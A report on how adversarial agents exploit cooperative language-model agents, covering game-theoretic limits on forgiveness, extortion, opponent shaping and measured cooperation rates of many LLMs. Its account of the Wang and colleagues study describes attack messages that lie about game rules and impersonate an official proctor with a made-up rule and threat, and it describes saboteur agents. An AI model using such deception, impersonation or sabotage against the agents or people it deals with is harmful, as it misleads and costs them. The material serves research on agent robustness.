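# Adversarial agents that exploit cooperative language-model agents

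## Cooperative agents, adversarial partners and exploitation

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to pursue a goal over many steps, taking actions as well as writing replies. Such agents search the web, write software, buy goods and negotiate. They increasingly work alongside agents that belong to someone else, and some of those agents may act against them.

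In this report, a cooperative agent is one whose training or instructions dispose it to seek joint benefit and to take its partners' statements at face value. An adversarial co-agent takes part in the same task or game but pursues its own gain at the others' expense, or tries to make them fail. Exploitation is an adversary's gain, or a victim's loss, that the victim could have prevented by acting differently on what it knew. This definition excludes losses to cheating that nobody could have foreseen, because they reveal little about the agent.

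Studies define "exploitation" differently. *Fig* (2026), which describes a tool for drawing out particular behaviours from groups of agents in games, uses the term only for taking advantage of a loophole or of a mismatch between the stated rules and how the game actually works. Exploitation in this sense need not have a victim. The paper classes harm to a partner as "betrayal" if an agent breaks an established arrangement because it benefits from doing so, and as "sabotage" if it deliberately reduces another agent's ability to reach its objective. Rates of exploitation reported in different studies may therefore measure different things.

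### How agents come to share a task

The course text *Natural Language Processing* (2026) divides an agent into four parts: the language model, which interprets the request and plans; the tools it can call; a memory that preserves context; and a decision cycle that determines how the agent uses the other three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding".

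Sometimes one developer builds several agents as a team. A supervisor agent may divide the job among workers, or the agents may collaborate without a leader. All of them are supposed to pursue the same goal, so an adversary appears only if something has gone wrong, for instance if an outsider has tampered with one agent's instructions.

Agents with different owners have a conflict of interest from the start. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which assistant agents represent consumers and service agents represent competing businesses. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on Claude models spent a week buying and selling real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, with no human approving the deals. The agents made 186 deals in the version of the market where the deals were real.

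In both arrangements, agents influence one another largely through text. In the negotiation games of *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), six agents bargain over a project such as an airport. On each turn, the model receives its private instructions (including its secret scores for the possible outcomes), the six most recent public messages and a prompt for the current round. It then writes private notes and a public answer, and the answer is added to the history that the next agent reads. The model therefore receives an adversary's sentences in the same stream of text as its owner's instructions, and has to work out from the text whose interests each sentence serves.

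A language-model agent's behaviour depends partly on its training, which has two main stages. In pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, which gives it broad knowledge but no settled manner of behaving. In post-training, they turn this base model into an assistant by training it further on selected examples (supervised fine-tuning) and by rewarding some outputs and penalising others (reinforcement learning). When the rewards come from human feedback, the model shifts towards the answers that people prefer. For mathematics or computer code, the reward can come from an automatic check instead. Developers aim to produce a helpful, harmless assistant that follows instructions. In an ordinary chat, the other party is a user whom the model ought to help. A rival negotiator's messages look much like that user's, so the habit of helping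 may carry over to the rival, but experiments have to test whether post-training makes agents exploitable.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the research borrows its games from economics, above all the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later came up with the story about prisoners.

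In the version used here, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore scores more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 point when they could have had 3. Taking turns at defecting is also worse than steady cooperation, because each player would average only 2.5 points a round.

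When the game is repeated, a player can respond to what its partner did in earlier rounds. The simplest cooperative strategy cooperates in every round, whatever its partner does. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. The table shows the points when each strategy plays against a partner that always defects.

| Round | Unconditional cooperator | Its defecting partner | Tit-for-tat | Its defecting partner |
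|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 0 | 25 | 4 | 9 |

Tit-for-tat's four points are one fewer than a player that defected from the outset would have earned against the same partner. It gives up that point to find out how its partner plays, while keeping open the chance of earning 15 with another cooperator. The unconditional cooperator learns the same thing in round one but keeps cooperating, so its losses from the second round onwards are exploitation in the sense defined above.

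In the table, the constant defector scores 9 points against tit-for-tat. It would have scored 15 by always cooperating, or 17 by defecting only in the last round. Constant defection benefits the defector only when its partner tolerates it. Tit-for-tat also has a weakness, because one mistaken defection can start a long run of retaliation. Strategies that sometimes forgive defections avoid this, but if they forgive too often, a defector can exploit them.

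### Reservation prices and surplus

Agents that trade face a different problem. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) illustrates it with a bag of rice. The buyer can get the rice elsewhere for $2 and the seller can sell it elsewhere for $1, so any price between $1 and $2 benefits both. These limits are their reservation prices, the worst price each can accept without being worse off than with no deal.

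A party's surplus is what it gains compared with having no deal. At $1.50, the buyer and seller each have a surplus of 50 cents. At $1.90, the seller has 90 cents and the buyer has 10. The two surpluses always add up to $1, so a price between $1 and $2 only determines how the parties divide the benefit. At $2.20, the buyer's surplus would be minus 20 cents, and it should walk away. Bargaining is a convenient setting for studying exploitation because an agent that can always refuse and get zero has no good reason to accept less.

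Normally each side knows only its own limit, so either side can bluff, or honestly misjudge how much the other can concede.

### What adversaries want and how they mislead

A greedy partner wants as much as it can get, but it does want a deal. Abdelnabi and colleagues express this with weights. Each negotiator looks for the deal with the highest weighted sum of its own score and its estimates of everyone else's scores. A compromising agent gives its own score no more weight than anyone else's, whereas a greedy one gives its own score far more. (The agents do not literally receive this formula. The researchers translated it into instructions, telling compromising agents, for example, to aim for a balanced deal.)

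A saboteur tries to make the negotiation fail. In the same games, it puts a negative weight on the score of the party it targets, and it receives more than 100 points if the talks collapse. No deal can bring anyone more than 100, so the saboteur always does better without one. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) gave the saboteurs in its simulated marketplace an even narrower goal, telling them that they would succeed only if honest agents ended up with less in total than they would have had without any saboteurs. A slightly better offer may satisfy a greedy partner, but it won't satisfy an agent whose goal is to make the others lose.

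Deception is a means that an adversary can use for either aim, or not at all. A seller that announces it will take nothing under $1.90, and sticks to that, is greedy but may be honest. A deceptive partner tries to profit from others' false beliefs. Miceli-Barone and colleagues grade honesty on a scale from 0 to 4. Outright lies score 0, statements that mislead while being technically true score 1, and withholding information without lying scores 2. An agent that helps the other side even against its own interest scores 4. They use words such as "lying" and "honesty" as metaphors, without attributing real intentions to a model.

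How much we should blame the victim also depends on what the adversary lies about. Some lies are about the facts of the deal, such as our rice seller's claim to have paid $1.80 wholesale, and the buyer usually has no way to check them. Lies about the rules can be easier to check. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find messages that made money for an attacking agent. In one of their bargaining games, the attacker offered its target 25 points out of 100 and claimed that a player's real score was the total minus its share, so the 25 was "actually" worth 75. The target could have checked this against its description of the game, so believing it is a much clearer failure than believing a false wholesale price.

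An adversary can also apply pressure by invoking urgency, insisting or threatening a penalty, without making any claim about the goods or the rules. Adversaries also combine these methods. In an auction run by Wang and colleagues, where the item was worth 30 to each bidder, one attacker posed as an official proctor and announced that any bid above 3 would count as a violation and become zero. The message combined a false identity, a made-up rule and a threat.

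### Measuring the harm

Researchers can measure the damage by what the victim loses, what the adversary gains, or whether the group as a whole fails, but these measures are not interchangeable.

In a bargaining game studied by Wang and colleagues, two players divide 100 points and each has to cover a private cost of 30, so any agreement leaves a surplus of 40 to share. Against one target, OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-120B, the attacker's average surplus rose from 20.5 to 65 after a search for better messages. The target finished at minus 25, although it could have had zero by refusing. The two surpluses still add up to 40, as they would after an even split, so counting agreements or adding up the players' points would not have revealed the exploitation.

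Such a study would even have penalised the right response, since a refusal by the target would have cut the total from 40 to zero. Similarly, in the prisoner's dilemma table, the unconditional cooperator and its exploiter earn 25 points between them, while tit-for-tat and the defector earn only 13. A saboteur reverses this pattern because it aims to make the group fail, and it may gain no recognisable profit from doing so.

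The victim's loss is the measure closest to what exploitation means, but its size depends on the baseline. The target above lost 25 points relative to walking away and 45 relative to an even split. When the adversary is a saboteur, the natural baseline is the same game without the saboteur.

An agent can also accept a smaller share without being exploited. In Anthropic's market, one agent asked $75 for an old folding bike and another offered $55. The seller's agent proposed splitting the difference, and they settled on $65, each giving up $10. In the games of Abdelnabi and colleagues, an agreement has to satisfy at least five of the six parties, and the agent leading the talks makes progress by proposing deals that lower its own score while raising the group's average. An owner may also want generosity. One of Anthropic's employees, who would be trading with coworkers, wanted to come across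 as "nice and not a haggler", and an agent that gives up a few dollars for such a person is doing what its owner wants. The rice buyer makes a concession if it knowingly pays $1.90 to close a deal quickly, but if it pays that price because the seller invented a rule that the buyer's own instructions contradict, the seller has exploited it.

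## Predictions from game theory and gridworld agents

An owner may want a generous agent, so it matters how much generosity an adversary can exploit. Game theory gives an exact answer for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### How much forgiveness is safe

Some agents base each move only on their partner's previous move. Such an agent cooperates with probability p (its reciprocation rate) after its partner cooperates, and with probability q (its forgiveness rate) after its partner defects. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0, and the unconditional cooperator has p = q = 1. Researchers can estimate both rates for a language model by counting how often it cooperates after each type of partner move.

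The payoffs are the same as before: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. These are the most common values in the literature, according to *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*. The partner's expected payoff in any round depends only on its previous move and its present one.

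| Partner's previous move | Partner's present move | Chance that the agent cooperates | Partner's expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | p | 3p |
| Cooperate | Defect | p | 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p |
| Defect | Cooperate | q | 3q |
| Defect | Defect | q | 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q |

A partner that always cooperates stays in the first row and earns 3p a round. One that always defects stays in the last row and earns 1 + 4q. One that alternates moves between the two middle rows and averages (1 + 4p + 3q)/2.

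No strategy can earn more in the long run than the best of these three. Whatever the partner does, each round falls into one of the four rows. The partner cannot switch from cooperation to defection twice without switching back in between, so the two middle rows occur equally often, give or take one round. Pairing these rounds up, each pair earns what alternation earns. The partner's long-run average is therefore a weighted average of the three payoffs above, which cannot exceed the largest of them. This holds even if the partner remembers the whole game or chooses its moves at random. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that if an agent reacts only to its partner's last n moves, the partner always has a best response (a strategy that earns the most against a fixed opponent) that follows a fixed rule based on its own last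 n moves.

Suppose the agent always returns cooperation, so p = 1. The table shows what each kind of partner earns per round as the agent becomes more forgiving.

| Forgiveness rate q | Always cooperates | Alternates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 2.80 | 1.80 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.25 | 3.00 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

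A partner that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points in the round when it defects (5 instead of 3). In the next round it expects 3q points instead of 3, a loss of 3(1 − q). Exploitation therefore raises its total score exactly when q is above 1/3.

Constant defection becomes more profitable than cooperation only when q exceeds 1/2. At q = 0.4, a constant defector earns 2.6 a round, less than it would by cooperating, but a partner that alternates between cooperating and defecting earns 3.1. An experiment that tests an agent only against a constant defector can therefore miss the agent's weakness.

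The less reliably an agent returns cooperation, the less often it can forgive defection. For any p above one half, the limit on q is (2p − 1)/3, which is about 0.27 at p = 0.9 and falls to zero at p = 0.5. The limit falls because a partner loses little by defecting against an agent that often fails to return cooperation.

Generous tit-for-tat always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives defection. With these payoffs, it can forgive up to one defection in three without giving a greedy partner a reason to defect.

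The limit assumes that the partner is patient and wants points. If the partner values the next round at only 90% of the present one, the limit drops to about 0.26. If it knows which round is the last, it gains by defecting in that round whatever the agent's q. The limit also does not deter saboteurs, which would accept a lower score to reduce the agent's. At q = 1/3, a constant defector earns two-thirds of a point less per round than it would by cooperating, but it holds the agent to two-thirds of a point per round instead of the 3 the agent would earn with a cooperative partner.

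### Why forgive at all

Tit-for-tat doesn't need to forgive a partner that never makes mistakes. But if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second accident may restore cooperation or lead both players to defect constantly. If accidents are rare but keep happening, the pair will spend a quarter of the time in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half taking turns defecting, for an average of 2.25 points.

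Forgiveness can end a chain of retaliation. If each player lets a defection pass with probability q, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average when q = 1/3 and nine when q = 0.1. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* reports simulations of evolution in a noisy version of the game where the players take turns. The successful strategies returned quickly to cooperation after a mistake and had some protection against defectors.

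Another approach, tit-for-two-tats, retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a single accident does no lasting damage. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes it as much more forgiving than tit-for-tat under noise while still resistant to exploitation. It does resist constant defectors, but a partner that alternates between cooperating and defecting never triggers retaliation. That partner would average 4 points a round, while tit-for-two-tats would average only 1.5.

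A longer memory helps if the agent uses it to vary its response with the number of recent defections. Glynatsi and colleagues calculated how forgiving an agent can safely be in the donation game, a form of the prisoner's dilemma in which a player cooperates by giving up some payoff so that its partner gains more. If the partner gains twice what the player gives up, an agent that remembers one round can safely cooperate 50% of the time after a defection. An agent that counts defections over two rounds can cooperate 75% of the time after one defection and 50% after two.

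### Extortion

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a subtler way to take advantage of a partner. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, they proved that a player can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, using a strategy that depends only on the outcome of the previous round. An extortioner uses this to claim a fixed multiple of what its partner gains over mutual defection. If the multiple is three, then in the long run:

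(extortioner's average − 1) = 3 × (partner's average − 1)

One strategy that enforces this cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it alone cooperated, 7/26 after it alone defected, and 0 after mutual defection. Against a partner that always cooperates, it averages 3.73 points and the partner averages 1.91. The partner can lower the extortioner's score by defecting, but only by lowering its own too, and if it always defects, both average 1. So a partner that takes the extortioner's strategy as given and maximises its own points will always cooperate. To resist, it would have to accept losses in the hope that the extortioner gives in first.

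An agent with p = 1 and q at or below 1/3 does not submit in this way. No strategy, including extortion, can average more than 3 against it.

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. Extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the game was long enough and the subjects knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs earned a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. Perhaps people see less point in punishing a program because they don't expect it to change its behavior.

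### What selfish and cooperative learners do

These results concern hand-written strategies. Starting in 2017, several groups instead studied what agents learn by trial and error in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds made of squares in which agents move around and collect things. The agents were small neural networks that started with no knowledge of the game. The usual training method was naive multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each agent learns to increase its own reward while treating the others as part of a fixed environment.

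Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, pointed out that real cooperation is usually a way of behaving over time that an agent has to learn, rather than a single choice. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples worth one point each. Either player can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice disappears for a while, leaving all the apples to the other. Firing earns no points, so the researchers measured defection by how often agents fired. Agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and much less when apples were plentiful.

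To check that this was a social dilemma, the researchers took peaceful agents from the rich environments and aggressive ones from the poor environments, played them against each other in every combination, and entered the average scores in a two-by-two table. The dilemmas they found in Gathering were mostly prisoner's dilemmas. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if they are close together when one of them catches the prey. Larger neural networks defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. The researchers' explanation is that defecting is harder to learn in Gathering, because it requires aiming the beam, while cooperating is harder to learn in Wolfpack, because it requires hunting together. The amount of defection that selfish training produces therefore depends on the game, and a more capable learner may be more or less cooperative.

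Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, tried to build an agent that could cooperate safely. In their game Coins, a red and a blue player move around a five-by-five board. A player earns a point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Agents trained on their own rewards learned to grab every coin, while agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards learned to take only coins of their own colour.

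The researchers then combined the cooperative and selfish behaviours in an agent they called approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating. Whenever its partner does something unexpected, the agent simulates how the game would continue and estimates how much the partner has gained compared with cooperating. Once these gains pass a threshold, it switches to the selfish behaviour for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then returns to cooperation. The researchers compared it with a "grim" agent, which switches to selfish behaviour permanently the first time its partner departs from the grim agent's own version of cooperation.

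| Strategy in Coins | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a defector, relative to a defector's | Partner's benefit from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defects | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Approximate tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |

The pure cooperator did best with another pure cooperator and worst against a defector. The grim agent behaved almost exactly like a defector because it mistook harmless differences in play for betrayal. Approximate tit-for-tat kept most of the benefits of cooperation and was the only strategy that made cooperating worthwhile for its partner. It still lost 16 points to a defector, partly because it kept offering to cooperate again.

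Lerer and Peysakhovich also held each strategy fixed and trained a new selfish agent against it. This is a harder test because the new agent can search for weaknesses that a standard defector would miss. The agent trained against the pure cooperator learned to exploit it, while the one trained against approximate tit-for-tat learned to cooperate, and both players earned more as a result.

### Exploiting a partner that is still learning

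A learning agent is also vulnerable because an adversary can influence what it learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method called LOLA. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two players' neural networks and V₁ is the first player's expected reward, a naive learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change it expects its partner to make in the next learning step. The agent can therefore favour behaviour that teaches its partner to cooperate.

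The prisoner's dilemma in the LOLA experiments gave each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got −3. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, so they defected almost all the time. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and usually arrived at tit-for-tat. But when a LOLA agent played a naive learner, it got −1.28 and the naive learner got −1.54, so the method that supported cooperation between LOLA agents also gave them an advantage over a less sophisticated partner.

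*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) goes much further than LOLA, which accounts for only the partner's next learning step. Its method, M-FOS, treats the partner's whole course of learning as a larger game. Each move in that game is a choice of how to play the next episode, after which the partner updates its behaviour. The goal is to earn the most over the full series of updates (100 in the prisoner's dilemma).

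With the same penalties, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. The naive learner would have done better by defecting every time. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative. It then alternated between defection and near-extortion, and the learner, which updated in small steps, never caught up. Against a different learner that always found its best response to the coming episode, M-FOS learned near-extortion without being programmed to use it.

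The gap was also large in the Coin Game, a version of Coins on a three-by-three board. M-FOS exploited its naive partner, scoring 44.26 to the partner's −24.62, for a combined score of about 20. Two M-FOS agents playing each other scored 20.56 each, for a combined score of about 41, double that of the first pair.

M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. Foerster and colleagues had found that a more elaborate version of LOLA could not exploit the original. Even M-FOS succeeded with only one of its two search methods, a genetic algorithm. With the other, the two players scored almost the same, −1.03 and −1.02. When an attack fails, the agent may be robust or the attacker may have searched badly, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

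### Unfamiliar partners and tampering

Most of these agents trained alongside the partners they later played with, so their scores may have reflected familiarity with those partners. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built a set of tests to control for this. A group of agents first trains together in one of 21 games. Some of them then play the same game with agents they have never met, without learning any further. The suite has more than 80 such scenarios.

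The researchers trained three kinds of agent, each in a selfish version and a "prosocial" version that shared rewards with the group. In a game based on the stag hunt, where cooperating brings the highest reward but is risky if others do not join in, two of the prosocial agents did about as well as their selfish counterparts during training. With unfamiliar partners, their scores fell closer to those of an agent acting at random. The researchers attribute this to the agents having met only cooperators in training, which left them open to exploitation by defectors. Confusion could also explain the low scores, but across the suite the unfamiliar agents generally scored higher alongside prosocial agents, which fits the researchers' explanation.

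Prosocial training was sometimes the better preparation. In Clean Up, where someone has to clean a river so that everyone's berries will grow, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random.

Other researchers attacked what agents perceive or believe. *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, a working draft by Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021), used a trading game in which each of two players receives one of 12 items, sends one of 12 signals and then privately requests a trade. Both score a point if their requests match. The players were trained using estimates of what each of them held, expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. The attack distorted these estimates during training, at strengths of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Pairs trained without the attack almost always found the best strategy within about 1,000 episodes, while attacked pairs did so far less often. The draft also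 proposed training an attacker to make agents defect in social dilemmas, but did not test this.

Their attacker had full access to its victims' networks, which a rival in a market would not have. Later attacks needed less access. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, disrupted cooperation by distorting agents' observations without access to their networks. Of the three attackers, the one in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) is closest to an adversarial co-agent, because it is a member of the team. It learned to lead the majority into poor joint behaviour through its own actions, in simulations and in a swarm of real robots.

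### What gridworlds leave out

Gridworld agents cannot talk freely. A player in Coins can take the wrong coin, but it cannot claim that the rules allow it, apologise, or pose as a referee. Even the signals in Fujimoto and Pedersen's game are 12 arbitrary tokens, and the Melting Pot paper names communication as the largest area of research that its suite left out. The rates p and q describe only how an agent responds to moves, so a language model with a safe forgiveness rate might still accept a good excuse every time.

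Gridworld agents also start with no habits, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about promises, revenge and the prisoner's dilemma, and is then post-trained to be helpful. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) adapts a training method called Advantage Alignment to language models and examines whether these human-like habits protect them from the failures of small networks. The habits could make a model more or less vulnerable to exploitation, since human writing contains both warnings about cheats and a great deal of politeness towards them.

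The victims of opponent shaping were also updating their network weights as they played. A deployed language model normally has fixed weights and adapts only to the text in its context, so the extreme results of Lu and colleagues may not apply to it.

### Four predictions for language models

1. **Unconditional cooperators are exploited.** An agent that keeps cooperating after defections will lose to a partner that seeks its own gain. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, this should begin at a forgiveness rate of 1/3 or lower, and an alternating partner should reveal it before a constant defector does.

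2. **Success with familiar partners does not predict robustness.** Agents that do well with copies of themselves, or with the partners they trained with, may do badly with a stranger that defects. If scores among cooperators turned out to predict scores against adversaries, this prediction would be wrong.

3. **Naive selfish training ends in defection.** Language models that learn to maximise their own reward in a social dilemma, while treating their partners as fixed, should become greedy even if they started out cooperative. The results from Gathering suggest that the effect will be weaker where resources are plentiful and defection brings little.

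4. **Reciprocity makes cooperation the adversary's best response.** A new agent trained to beat a reciprocating language model should end up cooperating with it. This applies to adversaries that want points for themselves, because a saboteur will accept the punishment if its victim loses too.

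## Repeated games against fixed opponents

An agent that forgives too many defections gives a greedy partner a reason to keep defecting. Researchers test whether language models are too forgiving by having them play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against simple programs. The programs follow fixed rules, so any unusual generosity must come from the model.

Early results conflicted on how cooperative language models are. In 2023, Elif Akata and colleagues reported in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that OpenAI's GPT-4 kept defecting after its partner had defected even once. A year later, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello reported in *Nicer than humans* that GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 cooperated more than people typically do. Both studies covered too few models to show which behaviour was typical.

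### Forgiveness rates of 25 models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten were cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Most games lasted ten rounds. In each round, the model received the rules, the number of rounds and the full history, and chose between two neutral letters, such as J and F, that stood for cooperating and defecting.

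The prisoner's dilemmas had thirteen scripted opponents, including one that always cooperated, one that always defected, one that played tit-for-tat and one that moved at random. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played both the scripts and one another. The nine most advanced models played only the scripts, and faced each one once per game.

Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. We can't tell from these rates alone which models can be exploited, because a model might cooperate 70% of the time with everyone, or always with cooperators and never with defectors. The reciprocation rate p and the forgiveness rate q distinguish these cases. For eight of the models, the table shows a partner's expected points per round, calculated from p and q with the three formulas derived earlier.

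| Model | p | q | Partner always cooperates | Partner alternates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.78 | 2.42 | 1.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 1.94 | 1.87 | 1.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 1.88 | 1.76 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 2.02 | 2.12 | 1.73 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 1.52 | 1.86 | 1.91 |
| GPT-5.3 | 34.0% | 1.8% | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.07 |
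| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.43 | 1.12 | 1.89 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 0.32 | 0.75 | 1.11 |

Constant cooperation is the best reply to 13 of the 25 models, including all six Claude models and the three Gemini 3 models. Against Claude Opus 4.6, it earns a partner about 2.78 points a round, compared with 1.18 for constant defection. A partner would gain by alternating between cooperation and defection only if Claude's forgiveness rate rose above about 29%, more than six times its measured value.

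GPT-4o Mini forgives too many defections. It returns cooperation only two-thirds of the time, so it can safely forgive about 11% of defections, but it forgave 18.3%. A partner gains slightly by alternating between cooperation and defection but loses by always defecting.

More often, a model gives its partner too little reason to cooperate. Seven models return cooperation less than half the time, and cooperating with them would not be the best reply even if they never forgave a defection. The best reply to GPT-5 Mini, one of the seven, is to always defect, but this earns only 1.11 points a round, barely more than the 1 point from mutual defection.

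Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated. A partner that always defected would earn more than four times as much from it as one that always cooperated. Affonso could not tell whether this behavior came from the model's training text or from its post-training.

No model cooperated after more than 24.1% of its opponent's defections, and the nine most advanced models each did so after less than 9%. Against an opponent that always defects, an agent that cooperates with probability q loses an average of q points a round, because it gets 0 instead of 1 each time it cooperates. The loss is less than 0.05 points a round for Claude Opus 4.6 and more than 0.2 for Llama 3.3 70B.

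### How far these figures can be trusted

The payoffs in the formulas match those in Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, but the rates p and q are averages over all ten cooperation games. In the other three versions of the dilemma, a lone defector gets 4, 6 or 7 points instead of 5. The 7-point version isn't really a prisoner's dilemma when repeated, because two players who take turns defecting average 3.5 points each, more than they would get from steady cooperation. Even someone playing against a perfect tit-for-tat player should alternate between defecting and cooperating in that version, which would benefit both players. Another of the ten games is about whether to visit a bar that may be crowded, and it is hard to say what forgiving a defection would mean in that game.

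The formulas also assume, not quite accurately, that a model reacts only to its partner's last move. In the standard game, the leading Claude models always cooperated with the constant cooperator, so that partner earned 3 points a round, not 2.78. The lower figure reflects the models' play in other games and with less reliable partners.

The assumption matters most for the Gemini 3 models. Affonso calls them "grudge-holders" and compares them with the grim strategy, which never cooperates again after a defection. But their low forgiveness rates don't show that they play grim, since tit-for-tat never forgives a defection either. Unlike grim, though, tit-for-tat cooperates again once its partner does. If Gemini 3.1 Pro played grim, an alternating partner would average about 0.5 points a round in the long run, far below the 1.76 in the table.

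Small samples are less of a concern. Claude Opus 4.6 forgave in eight of 179 opportunities and Gemini 3.1 Pro in one of 243. Either rate could be several times higher without making constant defection attractive.

The game also had a known length of ten rounds. In the last round, when nobody can retaliate, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell to zero from 54.1% in the ninth. People usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of such games. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but cannot rule out that they don't reason backwards from the end.

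A partner could take advantage of this by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth. If Claude cooperates in that round, it gets 0 when it could have had 1. This meets the definition of exploitation because the prompt told Claude which round was last, but the loss is small and happens only once per game.

### Games that may end at any time

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) removed the fixed ending. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament, and the models were told the chance. Most tournaments had 24 players, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Everyone played everyone else in each of five phases, and after each phase successful strategies gained copies while unsuccessful ones lost them. The more advanced models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5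 Flash, both considerably older than the best models in Affonso's study.

A single defection against tit-for-tat gains 2 points, then loses 3 in the next round if there is one. Cooperating therefore scores at least as well on average when the chance of the match ending after each round is no more than one in three, which is true at 10% and 25% but not at 75%.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
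|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini adapted to the short matches, but GPT-4o mini did not and had disappeared from the population by the third phase of the 75% tournament.

Most matches ended before GPT-4o mini could retaliate against a partner that exploited it. When the match did continue, the model cooperated again only 16.7% of the time, so excessive forgiveness didn't cause this collapse. An agent with a low forgiveness rate can still lose heavily to strangers it meets only once or twice.

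How often a model forgives also depends on its opponents, so a rate measured against one group may not hold against another. In the ordinary 10% tournament, GPT-4o mini cooperated after 15.5% of the rounds in which an opponent had exploited it. The rate was 47.3% in another tournament with the same chance of ending, where its opponents were mostly other language models and an algorithm that tries to infer each opponent's strategy. Perhaps GPT-4o mini treated isolated defections by cooperative opponents as mistakes.

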